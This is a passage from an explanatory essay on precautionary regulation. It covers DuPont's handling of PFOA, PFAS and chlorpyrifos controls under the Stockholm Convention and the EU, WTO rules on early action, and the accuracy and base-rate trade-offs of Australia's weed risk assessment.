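One member of that family, PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), is probably the best-documented case of waiting for demonstrated harm. Its carbon–fluorine bonds are so strong that it hardly breaks down in nature, and the human body takes two to four years to clear half of the PFOA in it. 3M began making PFOA in 1947, and DuPont used it from 1951 to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, which released it into the air, the Ohio River and unlined waste pits. TSCA allowed PFOA to stay on the market without a review because it was already there before 1976.

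Lawyers later obtained company documents that show what the makers knew. In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists reported that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats, and advised handling it with great care. By the late 1970s both DuPont and 3M had found it in their workers' blood. In 1981 3M told DuPont about eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to PFOA and looked at seven babies born to exposed employees, two of whom had defects around the eyes. Seven births are too few to prove much, and 3M later attributed the rat result to a laboratory artefact. But DuPont did not tell EPA that it had also found PFOA in one baby's umbilical-cord blood, which meant that the chemical crossed the placenta.

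In 1984 DuPont tested tap water from nearby communities and found PFOA in two public supplies. It told neither the residents nor the regulators. In 1991 it set an internal limit of one part per billion for drinking water, then measured more than that in a local supply. By the early 1990s its studies had found tumours in exposed rats.

This evidence came out because of Wilbur Tennant, a cattle farmer whose herd was dying beside a DuPont landfill. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, found references to PFOA in documents DuPont had to hand over, and wrote to EPA in 2001. TSCA required companies to report evidence of a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont, without admitting liability, agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's complaint that it had withheld such evidence for two decades. The default was therefore only part of the failure. DuPont did not risk losing an approval by keeping quiet, because the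 chemical was exempt from review, and the penalty was small for a company of its size.

### The C8 Science Panel

Residents near the plant sued DuPont in 2001. Under a 2004 settlement, the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel after the eight carbon atoms in PFOA. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link", meaning that a connection with PFOA among the residents was more likely than not. If it found a link, DuPont could no longer dispute that PFOA could cause that disease in the residents, although each patient still had to prove their own case. If it found none, the residents gave up their claims for that disease.

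DuPont paid for a survey in 2005 and 2006 that collected blood samples and health histories from about 69,000 people who had drunk the contaminated water for at least a year. Their median blood level of PFOA was several times the national median. The panel's researchers then followed about 32,000 residents and workers, checked reported illnesses against medical records, and estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions, the movement of air and groundwater, and where the person had lived. These estimates let them compare heavily and lightly exposed people within the same region.

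By the end of 2012 the panel had considered more than 50 health outcomes and found probable links with six conditions:

- high cholesterol
- ulcerative colitis
- thyroid disease
- testicular cancer
- kidney cancer
- high blood pressure caused by pregnancy

Even this large study left room for doubt. In the main analysis of cancers, the increase in kidney cancer was compatible with no effect at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and the result for testicular cancer was based on fewer than 20 cases. When the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans in 2023, it relied on animal studies and evidence of how PFOA acts in the body, and rated the evidence on cancer in humans as "limited". A rule that required conclusive proof that PFOA causes cancer in people might still not have been met, 72 years after the plant began using it. In 2017 DuPont and its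 former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,500 residents' claims for $671 million.

### The phase-out and the limits on drinking water

After 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, DuPont built its own production line. In 2006 eight companies joined a voluntary EPA programme to cut emissions 95 percent by 2010 and work towards ending them by 2015. Average PFOA levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 70 percent between 2000 and 2018. Contaminated groundwater clears far more slowly, so towns must filter it or find another source.

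In 2024, 63 years after the report on rats' livers, EPA set the first enforceable national limit for PFOA and its relative PFOS in drinking water. The limit is 4 parts per trillion for each, which for PFOA is 250 times stricter than DuPont's internal limit of 1991. The rule gave water suppliers until 2029 to comply. The EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would keep the limit but let suppliers ask for two more years, to 2031. It was still a proposal in October 2026.

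EPA has also proposed to withdraw the 2024 limits on several other PFAS, including HFPO-DA, the chemical that replaced PFOA in DuPont's process. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the agency had told a court that its previous leadership skipped a required public comment step. In January 2026 the court refused to strike down those limits without a full hearing, and it heard the case on 18 September.

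EPA had an easier task under the federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites, which covers substances that "may present substantial danger". Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the same appeals court upheld EPA's decision to put PFOA and PFOS in that class. The word "may" lets the agency act without certainty, but the contamination had already happened, so the law could only help decide who pays for the cleanup.

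It is hard to know what the opposite default would have achieved. A regulator who saw the rat liver findings in 1961 might well have approved PFOA with a handling warning. Requiring the company to file and update its data would at least have given outsiders the blood and water measurements decades earlier, when the plant could still have cut its emissions.

### What trade law requires of a country that acts early

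A government that restricts an import before anyone has shown harm may have to defend itself at the World Trade Organization. The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, or SPS Agreement, covers rules against pests, diseases and unsafe food. Article 2.2 forbids members to maintain such a rule "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 allows. Under Article 5.7, a country may act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but only if it bases its measure on the information available, then seeks the missing evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

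In *Japan–Apples*, decided in 2003, the United States challenged Japan's import restrictions against fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Japan accepted American apples only from orchards that were free of the disease, had a 500-metre buffer zone and passed three inspections a year. The WTO's judges found insufficient evidence that ripe, healthy apples had ever spread the disease to a new place, and ruled that the restrictions were out of proportion to the risk. As a fallback, Japan argued that its measure was provisional under Article 5.7. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that the article applies only when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two centuries, so Japan could not rely on the remaining uncertainty.

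In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel ruled on the European Union's treatment of genetically modified crops. The Union approved none between 1999 and 2003, although companies had applied and its rules provided for decisions. The panel held that this moratorium had caused "undue delay". It also ruled against bans by six member states on crops the Union had already approved. Those states said their bans were provisional, but the Union's scientific committees had assessed the crops. The panel therefore concluded that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment and that the bans were not based on one. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, and its ruling does not prevent a country from requiring approval before import.

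A country can therefore keep a permitted list under WTO law if it gives applicants an assessment and an answer. Early action is easiest to defend for an unfamiliar organism, because the evidence is insufficient, but the country must then seek more. Critics say the line between insufficient evidence and uncertain evidence is hard to draw. The Appellate Body eased this problem somewhat in 2008, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, when it accepted that new findings can make once-sufficient evidence insufficient. The SPS Agreement applies to only some hazards, and most industrial chemicals fall under other trade rules, which are less specific about science.

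### What speaks for each default

The case for allowing release starts with the cost of testing. Stephenson counts about 700 new chemicals entering commerce in the United States each year. At $500,000 each, testing them would cost companies $350 million a year. Some useful products would also never appear, because their makers could not expect to earn the money back. If only new products need testing, buyers may keep using older ones that are worse. The European Commission expected REACH to cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over eleven years, not counting the effects on its customers.

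EPA estimated that the 2024 limits on PFAS in drinking water would cost about $1.5 billion a year, more than four times the testing bill in the example. This suggests that a single family of missed chemicals can cost more than a large testing programme, though it does not prove that universal testing is worth the cost, since the tests might have missed the danger and the example leaves out lost products. Lawmakers can also reduce the burden by requiring few tests at first and more as production grows, as REACH does. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, a 2007 study by Keller and colleagues found that plant screening brought Australia considerable net benefits within a decade.

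The best argument for making the releaser supply the evidence is that the releaser usually has it or can get it most cheaply. Under the original TSCA, a company could sell a product without testing it, and testing could give EPA a reason to restrict it. Under REACH, the company needs test results to sell. This requirement matters most for releases that regulators cannot reverse, so a default of prohibition is easier to justify for persistent chemicals and breeding organisms, provided applicants know what evidence would be enough.

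This default also gives the party with the most to gain control over much of the evidence, and DuPont's record shows why that is dangerous. A regulator can reduce the danger by requiring that party to pay for a study without letting it run the study. DuPont paid for the C8 survey but chose the scientists jointly with the people suing it, and both sides agreed on what "probable link" meant before anyone gave blood.

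## Accepting a measurable trait in place of harm

A company that must provide evidence before releasing a new chemical can measure how it behaves in the laboratory, but cannot observe the harm it might cause after release. Toxicity tests are part of that evidence, but they do not measure the dose that people and wildlife will eventually receive, which depends on how much of the chemical builds up and where it travels. Chemicals law therefore came to rely on traits such as slow breakdown, which a laboratory can estimate before manufacturing begins.

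Regulators learned which traits to look for from past mistakes. *Global monitoring of persistent organic pollutants (POPs) in biota, water and sediments* (Guardans, 2024) describes how better instruments let researchers detect the insecticide DDT and the industrial chemicals called PCBs in Arctic birds and fish, far from where anyone had used them. These chemicals lasted long enough to travel, built up in living tissue and were toxic. Regulators could look for the same combination of traits in other chemicals without waiting for them to reach the Arctic.

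### The Stockholm Convention

Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants in 2001, and 186 parties had ratified it by August 2023. It initially covered twelve substances, including DDT and PCBs, and set out a procedure for adding more. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B and reduce unintended releases of those in Annex C.

The procedure starts when a party to the Stockholm Convention proposes a chemical. A review committee of 31 government-appointed experts then checks the proposal against the criteria in the convention's Annex D, *Information requirements and screening criteria*. The chemical must meet all four criteria, but there is more than one way to meet each.

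| Trait | Main evidence | Other evidence the committee may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Other signs that the chemical is persistent enough |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife |
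| Long-range transport | Worrying levels measured far from any source | Monitoring or models showing that it can travel; if it moves mainly by air, its half-life there should exceed two days |
| Adverse effects | Evidence of harm to health or the environment | Toxicity data showing the potential for damage |

Bioaccumulation happens when an organism takes in a chemical faster than it can get rid of it. If water contains one nanogram of a chemical per litre, a bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 means a fish in that water will contain 5,000 nanograms per kilogram. Log Kow is a cheaper laboratory measure of whether a chemical dissolves more readily in fat than in water. A value of 5 means the chemical reaches a concentration 100,000 times higher in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. The half-life in air determines how far a chemical travels. A steady wind of five metres a second would carry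 a chemical about 860 kilometres in two days, and if its half-life were two days, half of it would remain.

If the chemical passes this screening, the committee prepares a risk profile under Annex E, which covers its sources, its toxicity, the levels found in the environment and who is exposed. The committee must then decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is "likely" to lead to significant adverse effects that warrant global action. Under Article 8, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." This rule resembles the weak precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, but it is more useful because it is part of a procedure that specifies who decides and what they must find. The treaty does not attach a probability to "likely", so the experts can still disagree.

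The committee considers costs only at the next step, when it uses Annex F to examine possible controls, alternatives and effects on society. It then sends its recommendation to the conference of all the parties, which decides whether to list the chemical and may allow exemptions. According to the Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2020), a listing takes effect a year after the UN formally notifies the parties, except for those that opt out. Exemptions normally expire after five years, but the conference can extend them by up to five more.

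Most of this procedure concerns chemicals that are already in use. For new ones, Article 3 requires parties that already assess new pesticides or industrial chemicals to regulate them with the aim of preventing the production and use of any that have these traits. Such a party can act before the chemical is on the market, without waiting for an international listing. For chemicals already in use, the same article only asks parties to consider the criteria "where appropriate". The rule is stricter for new chemicals, when a mistake can still be avoided, but its effect is hard to measure because the chemicals it stops never reach the market.

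### Chlorpyrifos

Farmers have used the insecticide chlorpyrifos since 1965. The European Union stopped approving it in 2020, after the EU's food safety agency concluded that no exposure level could be shown to be safe and raised concerns about damage to children's developing brains. A worldwide ban under the Stockholm Convention, however, also required the convention's review committee to find that chlorpyrifos persists, accumulates and is likely to do harm far from where people spray it.

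The European Union proposed a listing in 2021, and the data on these traits were mixed. The half-life in soil is usually two to four months, below the six-month criterion, but studies have found half-lives from two weeks to more than a year. At the much heavier doses once used against termites, laboratory half-lives ranged from about six months to more than four years. Most studies of fish found concentrations in the fish less than 5,000 times those in the water.

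Researchers had found chlorpyrifos in Arctic air, seawater and ice, even though calculations gave it a half-life in air of only a few hours. With a four-hour half-life, about one part in 4,000 would survive a two-day journey. The calculations are based on typical conditions, but a chemical can last longer in cold, dark air or when it sticks to particles.

Annex D of the Stockholm Convention can accommodate a chemical like chlorpyrifos, because measurements in remote places count as evidence of transport and high toxicity can support the case on bioaccumulation. In January 2022 the convention's review committee decided that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria, and in September it discussed the draft risk profile. The Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention's *Draft risk profile* (2023) records that the committee still accepted the screening result but could not agree that long-range transport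 was likely to cause significant harm. It postponed the decision for a year. The UK government's *Impact assessment* explains that the committee needed more information on the adverse effects of chlorpyrifos that travels long distances.

Everyone accepted that chlorpyrifos was toxic, but its defenders could reasonably argue that the amounts reaching remote places were too small to matter. A trait shows what a chemical can do, but someone still has to estimate how much of it will reach those places. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Chlorpyrifos RME for comments 26 Feb 2024* (2024) reports that, in October 2023, the committee decided significant harm was likely. Thirteen parties and six observers then supplied information on controls and alternatives, and the committee recommended a ban with exemptions.

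The conference listed chlorpyrifos in Annex A in May 2025. According to the campaign group Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network, in *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025), the committee had recommended exempting seven uses, but the parties allowed 22 without asking the experts to review the additions. India's pesticide manufacturers, with their government's support, had strongly opposed the listing. AgriBusiness Global's *India* reports that they secured five more years of production and use for farming, animal health and protecting building foundations from termites.

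COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention* gives 9 October 2026 as the date when the ban was to take effect, about five years after the proposal. The exemptions can last another five years, or up to ten if the conference extends them. Chlorpyrifos was a borderline candidate, so it may make the procedure look slower and more contentious than it is for chemicals with more extreme traits. Even so, the committee still argued about harm despite using stand-in evidence.

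### The case for acting on persistence alone

REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, has a class for "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" substances that avoids part of this argument. Its limits are close to those in Annex D: a half-life above 60 days in water or 180 days in soil or sediment, and a concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water. The class requires no evidence of toxicity or long-range transport. Regulators can therefore treat these chemicals as substances of very high concern, as they would carcinogens, even if no toxicity test has found a problem.

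Nobody can confidently calculate a safe level for a persistent chemical that builds up in living things. Its concentration may keep rising for decades, and short tests on a few species could miss effects that appear after a lifetime of exposure. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, therefore requires companies to minimise emissions of these substances, and regulators use the amount emitted as a measure of the risk.

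In 2019 the environmental chemist Ian Cousins and three colleagues proposed dropping the test for bioaccumulation as well. Their article, *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, argues that continued releases of a very persistent chemical will keep raising its concentration, whatever its other properties. Higher concentrations make harmful effects more likely, including effects that nobody has thought to test for. When somebody discovers one, reversing the contamination will take decades or centuries. They concluded that high persistence should be enough to justify regulation.

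Persistence matters so much because the harmful level is usually unknown. By the stock formula, emissions of 100 tonnes a year would build up to about 144,000 tonnes if the chemical had a half-life of 1,000 years, but to only about 4 tonnes if the half-life were 10 days. If emissions continued, the stock of the longer-lived chemical would eventually exceed almost any harmful level.

PFOA also shows how a test for bioaccumulation can mislead. It does not build up much in fish, which can lose it through their gills, but it stays in human blood for years. Regulators who relied only on the usual measurement in fish would have underestimated how much it builds up in people. Many related chemicals dissolve well in water, so they can reach wells and crops through groundwater without first accumulating in a food chain.

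A rule based on persistence alone will restrict some harmless substances, because persistence affects how long harm would last but is weak evidence of how likely harm is. Many persistent materials are harmless, including glass, which lasts for thousands of years. Durability is also often the reason for using a chemical. A seal or coating that breaks down quickly may fail, and its replacement may need more material or a more toxic ingredient.

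These objections count strongly against automatically banning everything persistent, but less against requiring companies to have a good reason before they release large amounts of a very persistent synthetic chemical that disperses in air or water. This requirement would still restrict some harmless chemicals, but regulators could lift those restrictions later.

### Why half-lives are hard to measure

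Any rule based on persistence depends on a chemical's half-life, which varies with microbes, sunlight, acidity and temperature. In a typical soil test, a laboratory mixes the chemical into a sample, keeps it in the dark at a constant temperature for up to about 120 days and measures how much remains. If 70 percent is left after 120 days, the estimated half-life is about 233 days. This extrapolation assumes that the chemical keeps breaking down at the same percentage rate, but breakdown may slow as the remaining chemical binds to the soil.

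The temperature used to assess a chemical can determine whether it passes. Laboratories often test at 20 °C, while European guidance uses 12 °C as a typical outdoor temperature. The standard conversion multiplies the half-life by about 2.1, so a half-life of 90 days at 20 °C becomes roughly 190 days at 12 °C. The same chemical is well inside the 180-day limit for soil at the first temperature and over it at the second.

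Half-lives from field studies are more realistic but can mislead in the other direction. Researchers usually measure how quickly a chemical disappears from a plot of soil, but some of it may have evaporated or washed into a stream instead of breaking down. Chemicals travel long distances through this kind of loss, so a short field half-life can be a poor reason to call a chemical safe.

A regulator should therefore ask what a half-life measures before comparing it with a limit. The uncertainty matters most for chemicals like chlorpyrifos, whose measured half-lives fall on both sides of the limit, and much less for a chemical as stable as PFOA.

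### Substitutes and the case for groups

A ban on one chemical encourages companies to switch to a close relative that does the same job. The relative often works well for the same reason the original was dangerous. PFOS, a persistent chemical used in stain repellents and firefighting foam, was added to the Stockholm Convention's list in 2009. Some manufacturers replaced it with PFHxS, which has a similar structure and also stays in the human body for years. PFHxS was added to the list in 2022.

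PFOS, PFHxS and PFOA belong to the PFAS family, which has too many members to regulate individually. In *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026), the European Court of Auditors reports about 10,000 known PFAS, with more than 1,400 in production and use. It found that restricting one in the European Union takes five years on average, and that companies often replace a banned PFAS with another. At that rate, restricting 1,400 would take 350 years if regulators worked on 20 at a time.

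The auditors also concluded that REACH's rule of "no data, no market" was largely theoretical for PFAS, because companies had not supplied enough information to assess the hazards of most of these chemicals. Companies therefore had much the same reason not to test as under the original American law.

In 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed a single restriction on almost all PFAS. It would cover chemicals with at least one carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine, except for a few types that break down completely. The toxicity of these chemicals varies and is often unknown, but the five countries argued for treating them together because they all either persist or turn into other PFAS that do.

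### Essential uses

A ban on such a large group would stop some valuable products, so its supporters need a way to decide which uses should continue. The idea of an essential use comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. In 1992 its parties agreed that a use was essential only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible and acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers met this standard, so manufacturers kept using CFCs in them for years after most other uses had ended.

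In another 2019 article, Cousins and a larger group of colleagues applied the idea to PFAS. They classed ski wax as a use society could do without, and certain waterproof textiles as useful but with alternatives. They considered some medical devices and workers' protective clothing essential for the time being, a category that can shrink as better substitutes appear.

CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* notes that the European Commission committed in 2020 to phasing out all PFAS except where their use is proven essential to society. This kind of test shifts the question from the harm of each chemical to the need for each use. Need is often easier to examine before a release, since a manufacturer can show what its product does and which alternatives it has tried. But people disagree about what society needs, and an alternative that works in a laboratory may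 fail in a factory. The proposed restriction does not apply the test directly. REACH requires regulators to consider alternatives and costs for each use, so some uses could be exempted because switching would be expensive, even if few people would call them essential.

### The EU-wide PFAS restriction in late 2026

Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency had to examine the proposal. The risk assessment committee finished its opinion on 2 March 2026. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that the committee confirmed that the risks justify restricting PFAS as a group. The socio-economic analysis committee also supported a restriction, with exemptions for particular uses. It adopted its final opinion on 19 November, which Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* describes as the end of almost five and a half years of formal evaluation.

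No general ban was in force in early December 2026. The Commission still had to write the legal text, which it had first promised for the end of 2025, and member states had to approve it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation was planned for early 2027. The 2023 proposal gave companies 18 months to comply after the restriction took effect, and allowed many exempted uses another five or twelve years. If the final text keeps those periods, the first bans could hardly apply before the second half of 2028.

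Companies' concerns are easiest to understand in medicine. The law firm Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) warns that the two committees had recommended removing or shortening many of the proposed exemptions, which could affect medicines, medical devices and cosmetics. Environmental groups wanted a stricter ban, and the European Environmental Bureau's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS* (2026) calls for few exemptions, all with strict time limits. When a time limit expires, the use is prohibited unless somebody shows again that it is still needed. But if a medical device takes a decade to redesign and approve, a short limit could remove it from the market before a replacement is ready.

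Makers of fluoropolymers, the plastics that include Teflon, object to having their products grouped with other PFAS, because the molecules are generally too large to enter living cells and the finished plastic is fairly inert. Critics reply that factories can release smaller PFAS while making these plastics, and that waste treatment may release more. This is a good reply if the concern is how much persistent material is released over a product's whole life, but it also gives a company with very clean production a fair case for different treatment.

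A Commission study, described in The Brussels Times article *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050*, estimated that PFAS pollution will cost about €440 billion by 2050 if contamination continues at current levels. Its figure for health costs covers only a few PFAS that are already regulated, so the total may be too low. However, some of the money would go on cleaning up existing contamination, which a ban would not remove. The estimate shows that inaction is expensive, but it cannot be compared directly with the cost of replacing PFAS in each product.

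Work on the largest possible group of PFAS may also have delayed smaller measures that could have taken effect sooner. The auditors found that nobody had started another EU-level PFAS restriction since the five countries made their proposal, though some member states had introduced national bans.

Regulators acted faster on a narrower group, the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which are close relatives of PFOA with 9 to 21 carbon atoms instead of eight. Canada proposed in 2021 that the Stockholm Convention list them, and the parties did so in 2025, together with their salts and related compounds. Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026) reports that a regulation has now added them to the European Union's list of persistent organic pollutants. Restricting all thirteen chain lengths took about five years from proposal to European law, the average time the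 auditors found for restricting a single PFAS.

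## Setting a cut-off when dangerous cases are rare

The Stockholm Convention sets a limit for each trait of a chemical, such as a half-life of two months in water. Botanists have found no single trait that identifies weeds as clearly, so regulators who screen imported plants have to combine many weak clues into a score and choose a cut-off. Australia has done this since 1997. Its method is fairly accurate, but most plants brought to a new country never become weeds, so most of the plants it keeps out would probably have been harmless.

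### Forty-nine questions and one score

Australian officials use the Weed Risk Assessment to decide which new plants to add to the country's permitted list. Paul Pheloung developed it while working for Western Australia's agriculture department. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, assessors answer up to 49 questions about the plant's climate, its history in other countries, its undesirable traits, and how it reproduces, spreads and persists. Answering yes to a question about a weedy trait usually adds one point, answering no adds nothing or subtracts a point, and an unknown normally counts as zero.

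A few answers count more than the others. Water plants get five points. Highly domesticated plants lose three, since breeding tends to remove the traits that help a plant survive in the wild. If the Australian climate suits the plant, a history as a weed of farmland can add four points, and a history as a weed of natural areas can add another four.

| Total score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Accept |
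| 1 to 6 | Refuse until someone has evaluated the plant further |
| Above 6 | Reject |

Pheloung and his colleagues tested the cut-offs on 370 species, from serious weeds to useful crops. They wanted to reject the weeds, accept the harmless plants and leave few undecided, but no cut-off could have separated the two groups completely. Smith (1999) points out in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* that oats and a noxious grass, *Themeda quadrivalvis*, both scored 1. No serious weed scored lower, but one minor weed scored −7. A cut-off low enough to catch every weed in the test would have kept out oats and many other useful plants.

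The scoring puts the burden of proof on the importer. An assessor has to answer only ten questions, but leaving the rest blank does not help the importer much. According to Smith, a typical application starts with about five points, because importers usually choose plants that suit the climate and people will deliberately spread a plant they want. Such a plant needs at least five more reassuring answers than worrying ones to score below 1. Smith also found that accepted species had more questions answered than refused ones.

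For plants in the undecided middle group, officials can look for new information, compare costs and benefits, or run a field trial. Smith considered the trial the most dangerous option because it means planting and tending a possible major weed, and recommended dropping the middle outcome. Researchers in Hawaii instead added a short second screen, with questions such as whether birds spread a tree's seeds. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, reports that this kind of screen reduced the share of undecided plants from 27 to 10 percent.

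### Scoring *Miconia calvescens*

*Miconia calvescens* is a tropical American tree. Gardeners took it to Tahiti in 1937, and it has since replaced much of the island's native forest. *Hawaii-Pacific Weed Risk Assessment* (Chimera and Clifford, 2012) gives it 14 points under Hawaii's version of the system and lists the main reasons. With the standard weights, the score breaks down roughly as follows.

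| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Weed of natural areas elsewhere (Tahiti) | 4 |
| Grows from sea level to 6,000 feet | 1 |
| Tolerates shade | 1 |
| Grows back after cutting | 1 |
| Can fertilise itself | 1 |
| Produces more than 1,000 seeds per square metre | 1 |
| Birds spread its seeds | 1 |
| People easily spread it by accident | 1 |
| All other answers combined | 3 |
| **Total** | **14** |

Frangipani, a popular garden tree, scores −5 under the same system. Its toxic sap and tolerance of many soils count against it, but it has no record as a pest, grows poorly in shade, forms no dense thickets, depends on specialist pollinators and does not spread naturally from broken pieces.

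### Which answers predict best

The rest of the questionnaire covers the plant's traits, but its record elsewhere shows what happened after somebody released it in a foreign landscape. That result reflects everything about the plant, including traits nobody thought to ask about. Smith concludes that a plant's distribution and its history of invasion elsewhere are the best predictors of whether it will become a weed.

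The other questions performed less well. Related plants share many traits, so one large family of weeds can make an irrelevant trait look important. When Smith corrected for this, only two of the tested questions separated weeds from harmless plants in all three large plant groups: whether people were likely to spread the plant by accident, and whether water carried its seeds. A history as a farm weed separated them in two of the three groups. The test could not properly measure the value of some other questions, such as whether a plant had settled outside its native range, because nearly all the test plants had already settled in Australia.

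Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009), in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, examined the questionnaire scores of plants proposed for import or already held in Australian seed collections. Five questions reproduced the full questionnaire's outcome for 71 percent of species. They covered accidental spread by people, weedy relatives, a record as a weed elsewhere, tolerance of damage or fire, and spread from plant fragments. Much of the questionnaire may therefore add little, though using only those five questions would change the outcome for 29 percent of species, which is a large share.

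Weber and colleagues analysed the system's recommendations, not how the plants later behaved. False alarms are hard to find once a border screen is in use, because no one can observe whether a refused plant would have been harmless. Researchers therefore test the method mainly on plants that arrived before screening began.

### How accurate the score is

Pheloung, Williams and Halloy published the original test in *A weed risk assessment model for use as a biosecurity tool evaluating plant introductions* (1999). Experts had rated 133 of the 370 species as serious weeds, 153 as minor weeds and 84 as harmless. The model rejected every serious weed or flagged it for further evaluation. It accepted 54 percent of the harmless plants, rejected 7 percent and flagged the rest for further evaluation.

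Daehler and colleagues (2004) tested a slightly modified version in Hawaii on 172 species that experts had rated. The experts were 18 botanists and weed scientists, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2003). The score identified 95 percent of the plants the experts considered major pests and cleared 84 percent of those they considered harmless.

Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008), in *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, brought together tests from New Zealand, Hawaii, the wider Pacific, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. On average, the system correctly identified 90 percent of major invaders and 70 percent of non-invaders. It rejected the other 30 percent of non-invaders or reached no decision on them. Similar results from such different climates are good evidence that the system works outside Australia.

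The tests may still overstate its accuracy. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, notes that assessors often scored famous weeds whose history they already knew, whereas a good medical trial hides the diagnosis from whoever runs the test. Weeds also made up 77 percent of Pheloung's sample, so an official who refused every plant would have been right 77 percent of the time.

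The results also depend on how a weed is defined. Smith found 134 test species that the published weed lists treated as harmless, but the expert panel considered half of them weeds. With the published lists as the standard, only 40 percent of harmless plants were accepted, down from 54 percent. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* adds that the regional tests differed in their share of weeds and in how much evidence assessors required before answering a question. Some refusals counted as errors may also have been right, because a plant that looks harmless today may only be in its lag phase.

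### Why most refusals are false alarms

Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune (1999), in *When to ignore advice*, raised an objection that holds even if the accuracy figures are correct. It depends on the base rate, the share of all proposed plants that would become weeds.

Suppose importers propose 1,000 species, of which 2 percent would become weeds. The screen catches 90 percent of the weeds and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the harmless plants. It therefore refuses 18 of the 20 weeds, but also 98 of the 980 harmless plants, so only about 15.5 percent of its 116 refusals are correct. Even so, only two of the 884 plants it admits are weeds, or 1 in 442, compared with 1 in 50 if every plant were admitted.

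Estimates of the real base rate vary widely. A rule of thumb among ecologists is that about a tenth of imported species escape, a tenth of those establish themselves, and a tenth of those become pests, so about 0.1 percent of imported species become pests. Smith thought 2 to 5.6 percent was more realistic for plants that people import on purpose, since gardeners and farmers help them survive. Smith calculated that even at 5.6 percent, only about a quarter of the plants the system refused would have become weeds.

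Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, found that botanists had classed 1.8 percent of 7,866 ornamental species grown in Hawaii as weeds. Among the 815 species that had arrived more than 80 years earlier, the share was 11 percent. This may be partly because people planted the older species more widely, but many of the newer ones have probably not had time to spread. A regulator who cares about the next century should therefore use a higher base rate than one who cares about the next decade.

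Hawaii's screening suggests how many false alarms to expect. Chimera and Clifford report that by May 2012 assessors had scored 1,278 species and rated 528 of them high risk. If 11 percent of all the species scored, or about 141, were future weeds, at least 387 of the high ratings would be false alarms. The real number could be lower, because people may be more likely to request an assessment for a plant they already suspect.

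### When refusing still pays

A refusal can be probably wrong and still be sensible, just as a family might throw away a basket of mushrooms that has a 15 percent chance of containing a deadly one. Let W be the loss from admitting a weed and B the gain from admitting a harmless plant. In the example above, refusing the 116 plants avoids a loss of 18W and gives up a gain of 98B. It pays if

W / B > 98 / 18, or about 5.4.

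Refusal is therefore worthwhile if the loss from a weed is more than about 5.4 times the gain from a harmless plant. In general, the break-even ratio is f(1 − r) / (cr), where r is the base rate, c is the share of weeds caught and f is the share of harmless plants refused. The next table holds c at 90 percent and varies r and f. An f of 30 percent matches the regional tests if officials also refuse every plant left undecided.

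| Base rate | Harmless plants refused | Refusals per 1,000 plants | Share of refusals that are right | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 101 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 2% | 10% | 116 | 15.5% | 5.4 |
| 2% | 30% | 312 | 5.8% | 16.3 |
| 11% | 10% | 188 | 52.7% | 0.9 |
| 11% | 30% | 366 | 27.0% | 2.7 |

The base rate of weeds matters more here than the accuracy of the test. If 0.1 percent of plants are weeds, refusing a plant that fails the screen is worthwhile only if a weed does at least 111 times as much harm as a harmless plant does good. At 11 percent, refusal is worthwhile even if the harm and benefit are about equal. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune gave an example with a base rate of 2 percent and a screen that was 85 percent accurate for both weeds and harmless plants. The screen led to the refusal of 147 harmless plants and 17 weeds, or about 8.6 harmless plants for each weed.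 They therefore advised ignoring the screen unless a weed does at least eight times as much damage as the loss of a harmless plant.

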